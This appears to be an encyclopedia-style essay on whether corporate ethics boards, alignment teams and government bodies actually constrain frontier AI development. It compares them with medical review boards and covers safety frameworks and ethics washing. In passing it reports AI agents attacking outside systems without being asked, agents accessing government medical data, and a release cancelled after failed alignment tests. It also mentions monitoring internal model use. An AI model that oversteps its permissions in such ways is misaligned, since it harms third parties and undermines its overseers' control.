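# Ethics boards and alignment research groups as checks on AI development

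## What ethics boards and alignment groups are, and what would count as constraint

Ethics boards and alignment research groups are two ways companies and governments try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) development within safe and acceptable limits. An ethics board is a committee, inside or outside an organisation, that reviews its AI work against ethical or safety standards. An alignment research group is a team that studies how to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Both have spread since the mid-2010s. People disagree about whether they restrain anything, and much of the disagreement is about what they can change when an organisation sets them up to check its own AI work.

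Capability is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Alignment is how far the system pursues what its developers and users intend. A model that finds software flaws faster than its predecessor is more capable. Alignment affects whether it reports those flaws to the person who asked or uses them to get around a restriction. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

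### Five kinds of body

The names of these bodies vary (council, panel, office, team) and are not very informative. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board broadly, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". It is more useful to sort the bodies by who sits on them and whom they answer to.

- External advisory boards are panels of outsiders, such as academics and lawyers, who comment on the work that the organisation shows them. Some meet only a few times a year.
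- Internal review committees are groups of employees who examine particular projects, models or publications before these go ahead, usually on top of their ordinary jobs.
- Alignment research groups, which often belong to a larger safety team, do research. They produce training methods, tests and findings, and a finding restrains the organisation only if somebody with authority acts on it.
- Governing boards with a safety duty sit at the top of the organisation. They are boards of directors, or trusts that choose directors, whose founding documents oblige them to weigh safety or the public good alongside profit.
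- Government committees and institutes work for the state. Committees advise ministers and agencies, while AI safety institutes employ technical staff who test companies' models.

Companies also bring in outside evaluators for particular jobs. Those who work inside the company, with access to its staff, models and records, are called embedded evaluators. Schuett and colleagues observe that a body inside the company gets information more easily, while one outside it is more independent.

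### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company is planning a new frontier model and must decide how much computing power to use, what data to train on, and which abilities to aim for. The governing board can act at this stage if the directors must approve funding for a training run of this size. An internal review committee can attach conditions, and an external advisory board can comment if the company tells it about the plan. The company may also have a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. The levels that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt are called capability thresholds, and the planning stage is a natural time to ask which of them the model might cross.

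Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. It uses most of the data and much of the computing power, and it can last for months. The company's own researchers are best placed to notice trouble because they can test the unfinished model at intervals. Governments could also have a role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes evaluations during frontier training runs as well as after them, so that threats are found earlier. Further rounds of training then shape how the model responds to people. An alignment research group has its most direct influence here, because its methods are used to train the model.

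Next the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, and for misbehaviour. Alignment researchers may design some of the tests, the internal committee can read the results, and government institutes or outside evaluators can run their own tests if the company gives them access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the results were not good enough, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

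Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work before anyone outside can use it. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help design its successor. Helping to design a successor is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An advisory board or a government institute can easily miss internal deployment because outsiders may not know it has begun. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. The law may still apply to it, because "deploy" can mean more than public release in most of the definitions the paper covers, and some expressly include internal use.

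The next stage is public release, where the company decides when to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. A review committee has its most obvious task at this stage. After release, it can still ask the company to watch for misuse or restrict the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are combining safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy called defence-in-depth, so that the failure of one safeguard does less damage.

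Companies' accounts of this process can be vague about who acts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that divides governance into three stages, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide". Findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" in a central review that involves senior decision-makers. The assessors thought the process fairly clear but withheld a higher score because the framework gave too little detail about which governance bodies take part. Readers of such a document learn when a model will be reviewed, but very little about whether the reviewers can stop it.

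The timing of a review also limits what it can achieve. A body that can act only on release cannot influence how the company spent money on the model, how it built the model, or how employees used it before release, which may have gone on for months.

### From advice to prohibition

The powers a body may hold, from weakest to strongest, are advising, publishing, demanding changes, delaying and forbidding. A body that can only advise depends on its listeners, who can ignore the advice. If it can also publish the advice, ignoring it becomes more awkward, since journalists, customers and legislators can compare what the body recommended with what the organisation did. A body that can demand changes can make its approval depend on another test or a narrower release. If it can also delay the work, it can hold it back until the organisation meets the condition. A body that can forbid the work can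 stop it entirely, unless somebody else can reverse the decision.

Schuett and colleagues write that an external ethics board can bind a company through a contract, but the worst legal consequence of a breach is contractual liability, and the contract may let the directors override the board. They think it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to give an internal board's decisions legal force, and senior management can disband such a board at any time. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board whose decisions were binding, and it ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts.

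Bodies without legal force can still exert pressure. Members can resign publicly, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can press the directors. At a company short of skilled people, a threatened walkout may have more effect than a clause in a charter, so a body's formal rank is only a rough guide to its influence. Rank also has to be specified for each stage of development, because a committee that can forbid a public release may have no say over internal deployment.

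### Compared with what?

A constraint here is a stop, delay or change to AI work that the organisation would not otherwise have made. It is hard to establish what the organisation would otherwise have done. Suppose the review committee in the example objects to a release planned for 1 March, and the model comes out three months late, on 1 June. If a shortage of computing power would have delayed the model until the middle of May anyway, the committee accounts for about two weeks of the delay. If the sales department had already settled on June, the committee accounts for none of it.

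Outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without its ethics board or alignment group, so they can credit that body with too much influence or too little. A company may shelve a product because it works badly, costs too much to run or invites lawsuits, and then call the decision responsible. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethics bodies or statements to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Safetywashing is the related practice of presenting capability progress as safety progress.

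Observers can just as easily credit a body with too little. When an internal committee talks a team out of a project, nobody outside hears of the product. Some teams drop an idea because they expect a refusal, which leaves even the committee with nothing to record. Failures are more visible, because harmful products reach the public and failed objections may leak. A critic who counts only released products will therefore underrate the committee, and a company that counts every postponement as caution will overrate it.

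It is also hard to know what an organisation would have done without its review body. Leaders who set up a strong one may have been cautious to begin with, and might have made the same decisions alone. A review body can also displace other checks. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work, which would be especially harmful if the board could do only a quick check. The organisation could then end up less careful than it would have been without the board.

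The most persuasive evidence of constraint would be a dated plan from before the objection, a record of the objection, and a later plan changed in a way the organisation had a commercial reason to avoid. Testimony from people on both sides of the argument also helps, as does the behaviour of rivals. If every competitor postponed a similar product in the same month, the market is the more likely cause. A press release announcing that the company listened to its board is weak evidence, and so is a former employee's remark that nobody ever listened, unless there are details to check.

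### Medical research ethics committees

Medicine offers a useful comparison because its committees hold the strongest of these powers and the law backs them. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on human subjects. The main federal rule, the Common Rule, covers such research when a federal department that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or regulates it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the requirements. An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. Except in expedited reviews of low-risk work, a majority of members, including a nonscientist, must attend the meeting, and most of those present must vote to approve the study.

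The board can approve a study, require changes to it, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator reply. The institution's officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, also bars officials from approving a study without the IRB's approval (eCFR, *Review by institution*). Federally supported research may not begin until the institution has certified the IRB's approval. The board reviews most riskier studies again at least once a year. It can send an observer, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

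The committee that holds this power may consist almost entirely of the institution's own people, since the rule requires only one unaffiliated member. Its refusals are binding because someone outside the institution controls the money. Each institution must give the government a written assurance that it will comply. Federal departments may not fund research that fails to meet the requirements, and if an institution materially fails to comply, a department can suspend or end its support and count the failure against later applications. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) notes that suspending an institution's assurance effectively stops all its research that needs IRB review.

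In July 2001, the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended almost all of Johns Hopkins University's federally funded research on people after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after taking part in an asthma experiment there. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension affected 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers, and that the university would temporarily lose $300 million in federal money. The regulator blamed the university's ethics committee, which the university had not defied, for approving the study without proper precautions, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001). The suspension came on a Thursday, and by the following Monday the regulator had approved a plan to correct the faults and resume research. Institutions therefore have a reason to want a committee that works, as well as a reason to obey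 it.

As a model for AI, however, the IRB is narrow in scope. The Common Rule protects research subjects, and it directs IRBs to disregard the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much of the concern about frontier models is about those effects. The rule would also mostly not cover a company that trained a model on public text with its own money, since it exempts secondary research on publicly available information and applies only to research that is federally supported or regulated. HHS is considering a revision that would expand the exemptions.

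Even with this legal backing, nobody has good evidence of how much IRBs protect people. They must keep minutes that record votes and the basis for requiring changes or rejecting a study, and these could help in judging them. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that federal regulators inspect few of the roughly 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Those inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency had assessed whether the reviews protected subjects effectively, partly because no validated measures existed and partly because IRBs are only one of several safeguards. In October 2024 the agencies had a panel of experts discuss four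 ways of measuring effectiveness, but the Department of Health and Human Services had not adopted any new approach when GAO closed its recommendation on the subject.

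## The case that bodies inside companies restrain AI development

AI companies' own committees and safety teams have far less legal backing than an IRB. Their defenders argue that a well-designed body with the right members can still restrain its company, and that a company's restraint can lead its competitors to do the same. Schuett and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to design such a body. They wrote for developers of the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and judged each design option by how much it would reduce risk. They were mainly concerned with accidents or misuse that could harm large numbers of people, including unlikely but very severe disasters.

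### Designing an ethics board

A company setting up an ethics board has to choose its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision process and resources. Schuett and colleagues suggest six responsibilities, which can be combined. The board could advise the directors on strategy, for instance by arguing for more safety research or against a military partnership. Directors are worth persuading because they can replace senior executives, but an ethics board usually cannot force them to act. The board could also interpret the company's ethical principles. For example, it might rule that releasing an easily misused model would breach Google's principle "be socially beneficial". Such rulings have more effect when they are binding and the principles are public, because outsiders can then hold the company to them.

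The board could also oversee model releases, which the authors consider one of the most important points at which to reduce risk. It might require that customers reach a model only through an interface the company controls, so that the company can check who they are and cut off abusers. It could support risk assessments by commissioning an outside audit, or review how the company manages risk in general, which is mainly useful if the company has no internal audit department. Finally, it could protect whistleblowers, for example by going to the directors if a research lead threatens to fire an engineer for speaking up about a severe flaw. The authors find this last role very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse".

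A board's legal structure affects how safely its members can oppose management. Members of an internal board are employees, with less protection if they push for unpopular measures. An external board is a separate legal entity that could serve several companies and build up expertise. Few companies are likely to accept one, because its independence would reduce their control. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, is an elaborate example of this separation. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and that company contracts the board's members, though Meta still appoints the trustees.

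On membership, Schuett and colleagues put most weight on the first appointments, because a bad choice can destroy a board before it does anything. They suggest that a special committee make them. After that, the board should choose its own new members. Otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and a decision the member made should never count as one. Senior members can more easily get information and be heard, which matters most on a board that can only advise. Members also need enough time for the work. The outside board at Axon, a maker of police technology, had two official meetings a year. Members with an hour or two a week cannot examine a frontier model closely before release. Full-time members could, but they are expensive and hard to find.

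Voting rules can determine whether an ethics board ever objects to anything. If a ten-member board needs two-thirds of all its members to act, it needs seven votes, so when three members are absent, a single dissenter can block it. If only the company can call emergency meetings, the board may learn of a release too late. A contract that makes the board's decisions binding can also limit the power of the company's directors to override them, for instance by requiring the directors to reach the same majority as the board.

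Meta's board has had a budget of $20 million a year, and Meta pays several years in advance, so it cannot easily use the money to influence a ruling. Information is harder to secure than money because managers may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. The authors advise boards to check managers' claims with internal auditors, outside reviewers and a few trusted employees.

The paper makes modest claims for ethics boards. It describes a board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company, and argues that the duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high. A board's value depends mostly on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission. The paper gives few examples of boards that reduced risk. It reports that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system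 that predicts the shapes of proteins, but the evidence it cites is DeepMind's own blog post. It also reports failures, including a Google advisory council that closed a week after its announcement. The paper is therefore better evidence of what would make a board stronger than of what boards have achieved.

### What insiders know

Alignment researchers inside companies make a more practical argument, that good ideas from outside are hard to use. Rohin Shah leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He explained the difficulty in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. Google has to produce one version of Gemini, its main model, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages,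 running quickly and behaving safely. A change that improves safety can damage something that seems unrelated, and only people with access to the model and its tests can find and fix that damage. Shah said his team now needed people to put obvious safeguards into the product more than it needed people to look for ideal ones. He called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safe.

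Insiders can sometimes affect a release directly. Shah said Google DeepMind tests models before every launch for present-day harms, such as inciting violence or helping someone write a suicide note, and does not launch a model whose results are bad enough. How much this restrains the company depends on how bad the results must be to stop a launch. He also said that a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, and advised outsiders to think of companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. Even a well-placed safety team therefore has to compete to get its improvements into the next model. Outsiders also contribute, and the external work Shah found most useful came from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to misbehave.

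Insiders may also be the first to see danger and warn the public. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier company, argues that most engineers probably could not do this. Companies fear leaks and will probably reserve the most sensitive information for senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise. An employee gets only one chance to raise the alarm, and the evidence has to be clear. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' systems. His former colleagues knew a great deal about the risks, and many were terrified by them, but he thought competition pushed every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

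### Who would replace them

Benton also described why many of those colleagues stay. They want to do right by the world but feel trapped in a race. They think that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). It argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

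On this argument, the value of staying is the difference between what a careful employee does and what their successor would do. If the successor would run the same tests just as well, leaving makes no difference. The value of staying should be largest where careful people are rare. Similarly, Buck Shlegeris (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, writes in *Ten people on the inside* and the discussion below it that he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He thinks the argument does not apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

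Almost anyone can use this argument to justify almost any job, and there is little evidence about who replaces the people who leave. Working at the company may also change the careful employee. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining Anthropic although he thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He accepted Anthropic shares for the time being, but acknowledged that staff who hold them lose money when they persuade the company to put safety ahead of sales. An Anthropic employee replied that this barely affected their own decisions, and another commenter pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. A fair comparison would therefore be between the successor and the careful employee as changed by several years of shares, friendships and status at the company. Yoshua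 Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, reached the opposite conclusion to Carlsmith's in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

### Cheap safeguards

Shlegeris also thought a few committed people could achieve something in a company that does not take them seriously. He imagined a rushed developer that only professes concern about AI risk and employs ten people who are really worried that its models might work against it. As in many start-ups, staff can begin projects without much permission. But the ten have little influence, and they keep their jobs only if letting them work is easier than firing them. Their safeguards must use few resources, and he sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards must also require very little of other staff, because the company will remove any that make someone else's job harder. He therefore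 favours methods whose complicated parts stay within the safety team.

Shah objected in the comments that there are "approximately zero useful things" that can be done without making anyone's work harder. He also thought the ten people's likely share of computing power was closer to 0.3%. They might be 1% of the research staff, but their work uses less computing power than capability research, and the company would value it less. Still, he thought useful safety work was possible with 0.3%. He conceded that the team might get away with checking records of the company's internal use of its models after the event, which would inconvenience others only slightly. Other commenters thought the company might confine its riskiest project to a small trusted group, or stop hiring people who worry about such risks.

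A safeguard of this kind constrains a company that would not otherwise have adopted it. But ten people who keep their jobs by never getting in the way would struggle to delay a release. They would mostly influence how the company monitors a model it has already decided to build.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extends the argument to the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" that works through hiring:

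1. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some job candidates choose that company because of the practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X".
3. The rival companies learn that they are losing people over the practice. After a few candidates have said so, Amodei writes, they become much more interested in it "almost without fail".
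4. Rivals adopt the practice.

Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy published safety methods. Amodei stresses that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The strategy relies on competition for skilled people, and probably works best for practices that candidates can see. Careful reading of test results, for example, is hard to advertise. The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own account. Because he asks recruits to pass on the message, rivals may overestimate how much the practice mattered to those recruits.

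Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread from one company to others. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one, many of them using Anthropic's as a model, and note that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

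The order of events and the similarity of the documents are good evidence that Anthropic supplied the template, but much weaker evidence of why rivals wanted one. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a commentator's essay, notes that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity. Both explanations may be partly right, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to copy the nearest available policy. Records from inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind could help to settle the question, especially drafts from before September 2023 or notes on job candidates who had turned the companies down. Without such records, the claim that competition for staff spread the frameworks rests mainly on Amodei's account.

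The evidence of direct influence is stronger for embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the proposal within days and said his company would adopt the practice. That speed makes lost recruits an unlikely reason. Altman said that pacing AI development had already been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI. Swarms of the company's own AI agents had also recently attacked outside systems without being asked to. A public challenge after that embarrassing incident is a more likely cause.

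A framework restrains a company only if it changes what the company does. Anthropic says its own did. To meet its standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, it developed filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. Some other companies have since installed similar filters. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports a remark by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that rivals sometimes use the strictness of these safeguards as a selling point against the company. If so, Anthropic had a commercial reason to be less strict, which strengthens the case that the framework constrained it. Evidence from customers or competitors would be better than the chief executive's word.

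Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It promised to publish more about its risks, but Williams and Freund worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without doing the same. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

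### The cost of leading

The strategy works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A stronger model gives rivals something to match and gives their investors a reason to spend more. A company could therefore improve its rivals' safeguards while leaving everyone less time to make those safeguards work.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has made mistakes but that its record supports the strategy. In October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially but made AI safer. Constantin reports one of them, the delayed release of Anthropic's powerful Mythos-class models. Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei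 said the delay had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also argues that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By late 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model.

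The Mythos decision is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic slows the field, since a company can hold back a release without slowing its own research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (November 2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. This finding does not refute Amodei, because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful leadership has kept the pace down.

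Some critics accept that rivals copy Anthropic but object that the "top" is far too low. If the best company's safeguards are still badly inadequate, getting everyone to match them does too little to make up for speeding everyone up. They also cite Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a company could set an example from second place while pushing the frontier less. The disagreement is partly about how much influence a company would lose by falling back, and there is little evidence on that.

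Some of the further evidence about the limits of what a company can do alone comes from Anthropic. Carlsmith wrote when he joined that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at a level of risk that a prudent and coordinated civilisation would accept. Anthropic itself said in February 2026 that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers, in which RAND judged that standard of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators and keep to limits on how fast they advance.

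## The case that they take the place of binding rules

In his November essay, Amodei also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, thought that settled the matter. Since the late 2010s, critics who accuse companies of ethics washing have made a stronger claim, that a company's voluntary committees and codes can be part of the reason binding rules are missing or weak. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

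1. A company sets up an ethics body or publishes a code, which signals that it is taking responsibility for the risks.
2. Legislators and voters who believe the signal press less hard for binding rules, or wait to see what the body achieves.
3. The company keeps control of the body. It can choose the members, ignore their advice or close the body down.
4. The public ends up with a weaker check than the law it would otherwise have had.

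The argument does not require board members to be insincere, since a conscientious ethicist on a powerless board may reassure the public more than a cynical one. Company control is the easiest part to show, since Google could close its 2019 advisory council at will, as MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* describes. It is much harder to show that the reassurance weakens the demand for law, because that depends on what legislators would have done without it.

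Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, described ethics as the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. He recalled a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

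Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, and he asked why the Commission did not simply call on companies to comply with it. Nobody could go to court over a breach of the guidelines. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without saying when it would act, so he expected the guidelines to become binding only if companies violated them often and publicly enough, which would give anyone who wanted binding rules a reason to break the voluntary ones.

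### The EU's expert group

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote those guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented European universities on it. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) described both delaying and avoiding regulation as ethics washing. The slides listed 23 of the group's 52 members as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. The software company SAP in effect had three representatives: an employee, the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

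Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and covert AI systems. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Klöver and Fanta found neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" in the final version, which discusses "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

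Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks of AI. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had helped get the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Readers can verify that the red lines are missing, but the account of who removed them comes from two members who had wanted to keep them.

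Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the group kept a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. The group dropped the section, and might have done so even without any company members.

The group's timetable is better evidence of delay. The group's other job was to recommend laws and investments, and Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws because it feared that the guidelines would be late. The discussion was still on hold when the guidelines came out in April 2019, so work on the voluntary guidelines delayed work on binding rules for about five months.

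Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but the best document in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He objected to their central idea of "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that the phrase made an investment strategy look respectable. Häggström (2019), who had helped him write passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger still thought the basic European idea was exactly right, because trustworthy technology might help Europe compete with the United States and China.

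### Paying for the debate

Rodrigo Ochigame extended the charge from committees to university research. *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) describes his 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. Ito financed many projects through a $27 million fund for AI ethics. Most of the fund's money came from technology investors, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI.

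Ochigame distinguished between voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and restrictive laws that limit or ban a technology's use. He argued that companies can accept the first two, and that research on "fair" algorithms helps them by presenting the problem as a matter of technical adjustment. Microsoft, for example, lobbied for facial recognition laws that required tests for bias. In the same year, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed strict bans.

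His most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and charities also joined. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such tools altogether, but the draft treated the tools' flaws as technical problems. After they complained, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ito privately told an investor that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

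Ochigame thought this addition was an easy concession because none of the major companies sold such tools. But companies with no product at stake also had little to gain from a weak statement, so the softening may have come from an ordinary search for consensus. His evidence shows that organisations with company money and members favoured moderate measures, but not that legislators changed their minds. The four cities passed their bans while corporate ethics programmes were multiplying. He also accepts that some of the funded research is useful.

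### Whether law came anyway

Early signs in Europe were poor. After the European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from its expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that it had not listened to its experts. Yet the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI, and the Commission can fine companies that break it.

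Some of the dropped red lines later became law in the EU AI Act. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Another provision requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The proposed red line on autonomous weapons did not become law, because the Act does not cover purely military systems. The Act's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines, which suggests that the law drew partly on the group's voluntary work.

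In Europe, at least, voluntary ethics did not prevent legislation, though it may have delayed or softened it. The group's work on laws paused for about five months of the six years between the group's creation and the Act's adoption. Nobody knows whether the Commission would have moved faster without the group, or would have had less to propose.

Voluntary practice seems to have affected the content of US law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared several state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Ochigame's argument would predict this result, but so would the race to the top, since it is easier to require what companies already do. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know whether the stricter bills would have passed without company frameworks to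 copy. Lobbying and ordinary compromise could also explain why they failed.

### Ethics bashing

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that people use the language of ethics to defend deregulation and self-regulation. But she thought some critics had made the opposite mistake, which she called ethics bashing, by treating moral philosophy as ivory-tower talk or a tool of industry. She saw ethics as a way of evaluating competing policies, which would include proposed laws. Metzinger's complaint about the loss of the red lines depends on ethics in this sense, because it rests on the moral claim that some uses of AI are wrong whatever their benefits.

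Wagner suggested tests for whether ethical work is serious. It should involve everyone affected early and regularly, allow independent outside oversight, and explain how decisions are made. It should also apply a stable set of justifiable standards, never substitute for human rights, and make clear what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. These tests are useful, but an ethics board could pass all of them and still have no power to stop a release.

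### Who should decide on a release

That power was disputed in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model scored poorly on alignment tests. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all". He criticised OpenAI for repeatedly failing to contain its models and for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

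Jackson's main objection applies to any company. Having the best model is profitable, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors might not be as careful, and those that were behind had strong reasons to ignore safety concerns. He therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

One reader replied that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. Under Jackson's proposal, a company could still make that decision alone, as universities can under the rules for medical research, but it would need someone else's agreement to release a model.

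Jackson doubted that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. His argument requires only that a company can't be relied on to make good decisions, not that it acts in bad faith. There is also little sign that OpenAI's restraint reassured Congress. In October, Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that members of both parties were increasingly calling for regulation.

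### Anthropic's draft bill

By then companies were also proposing laws. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. In June 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) called for a way to block or deter dangerous models. It also opposed letting federal law override state law (preemption) unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

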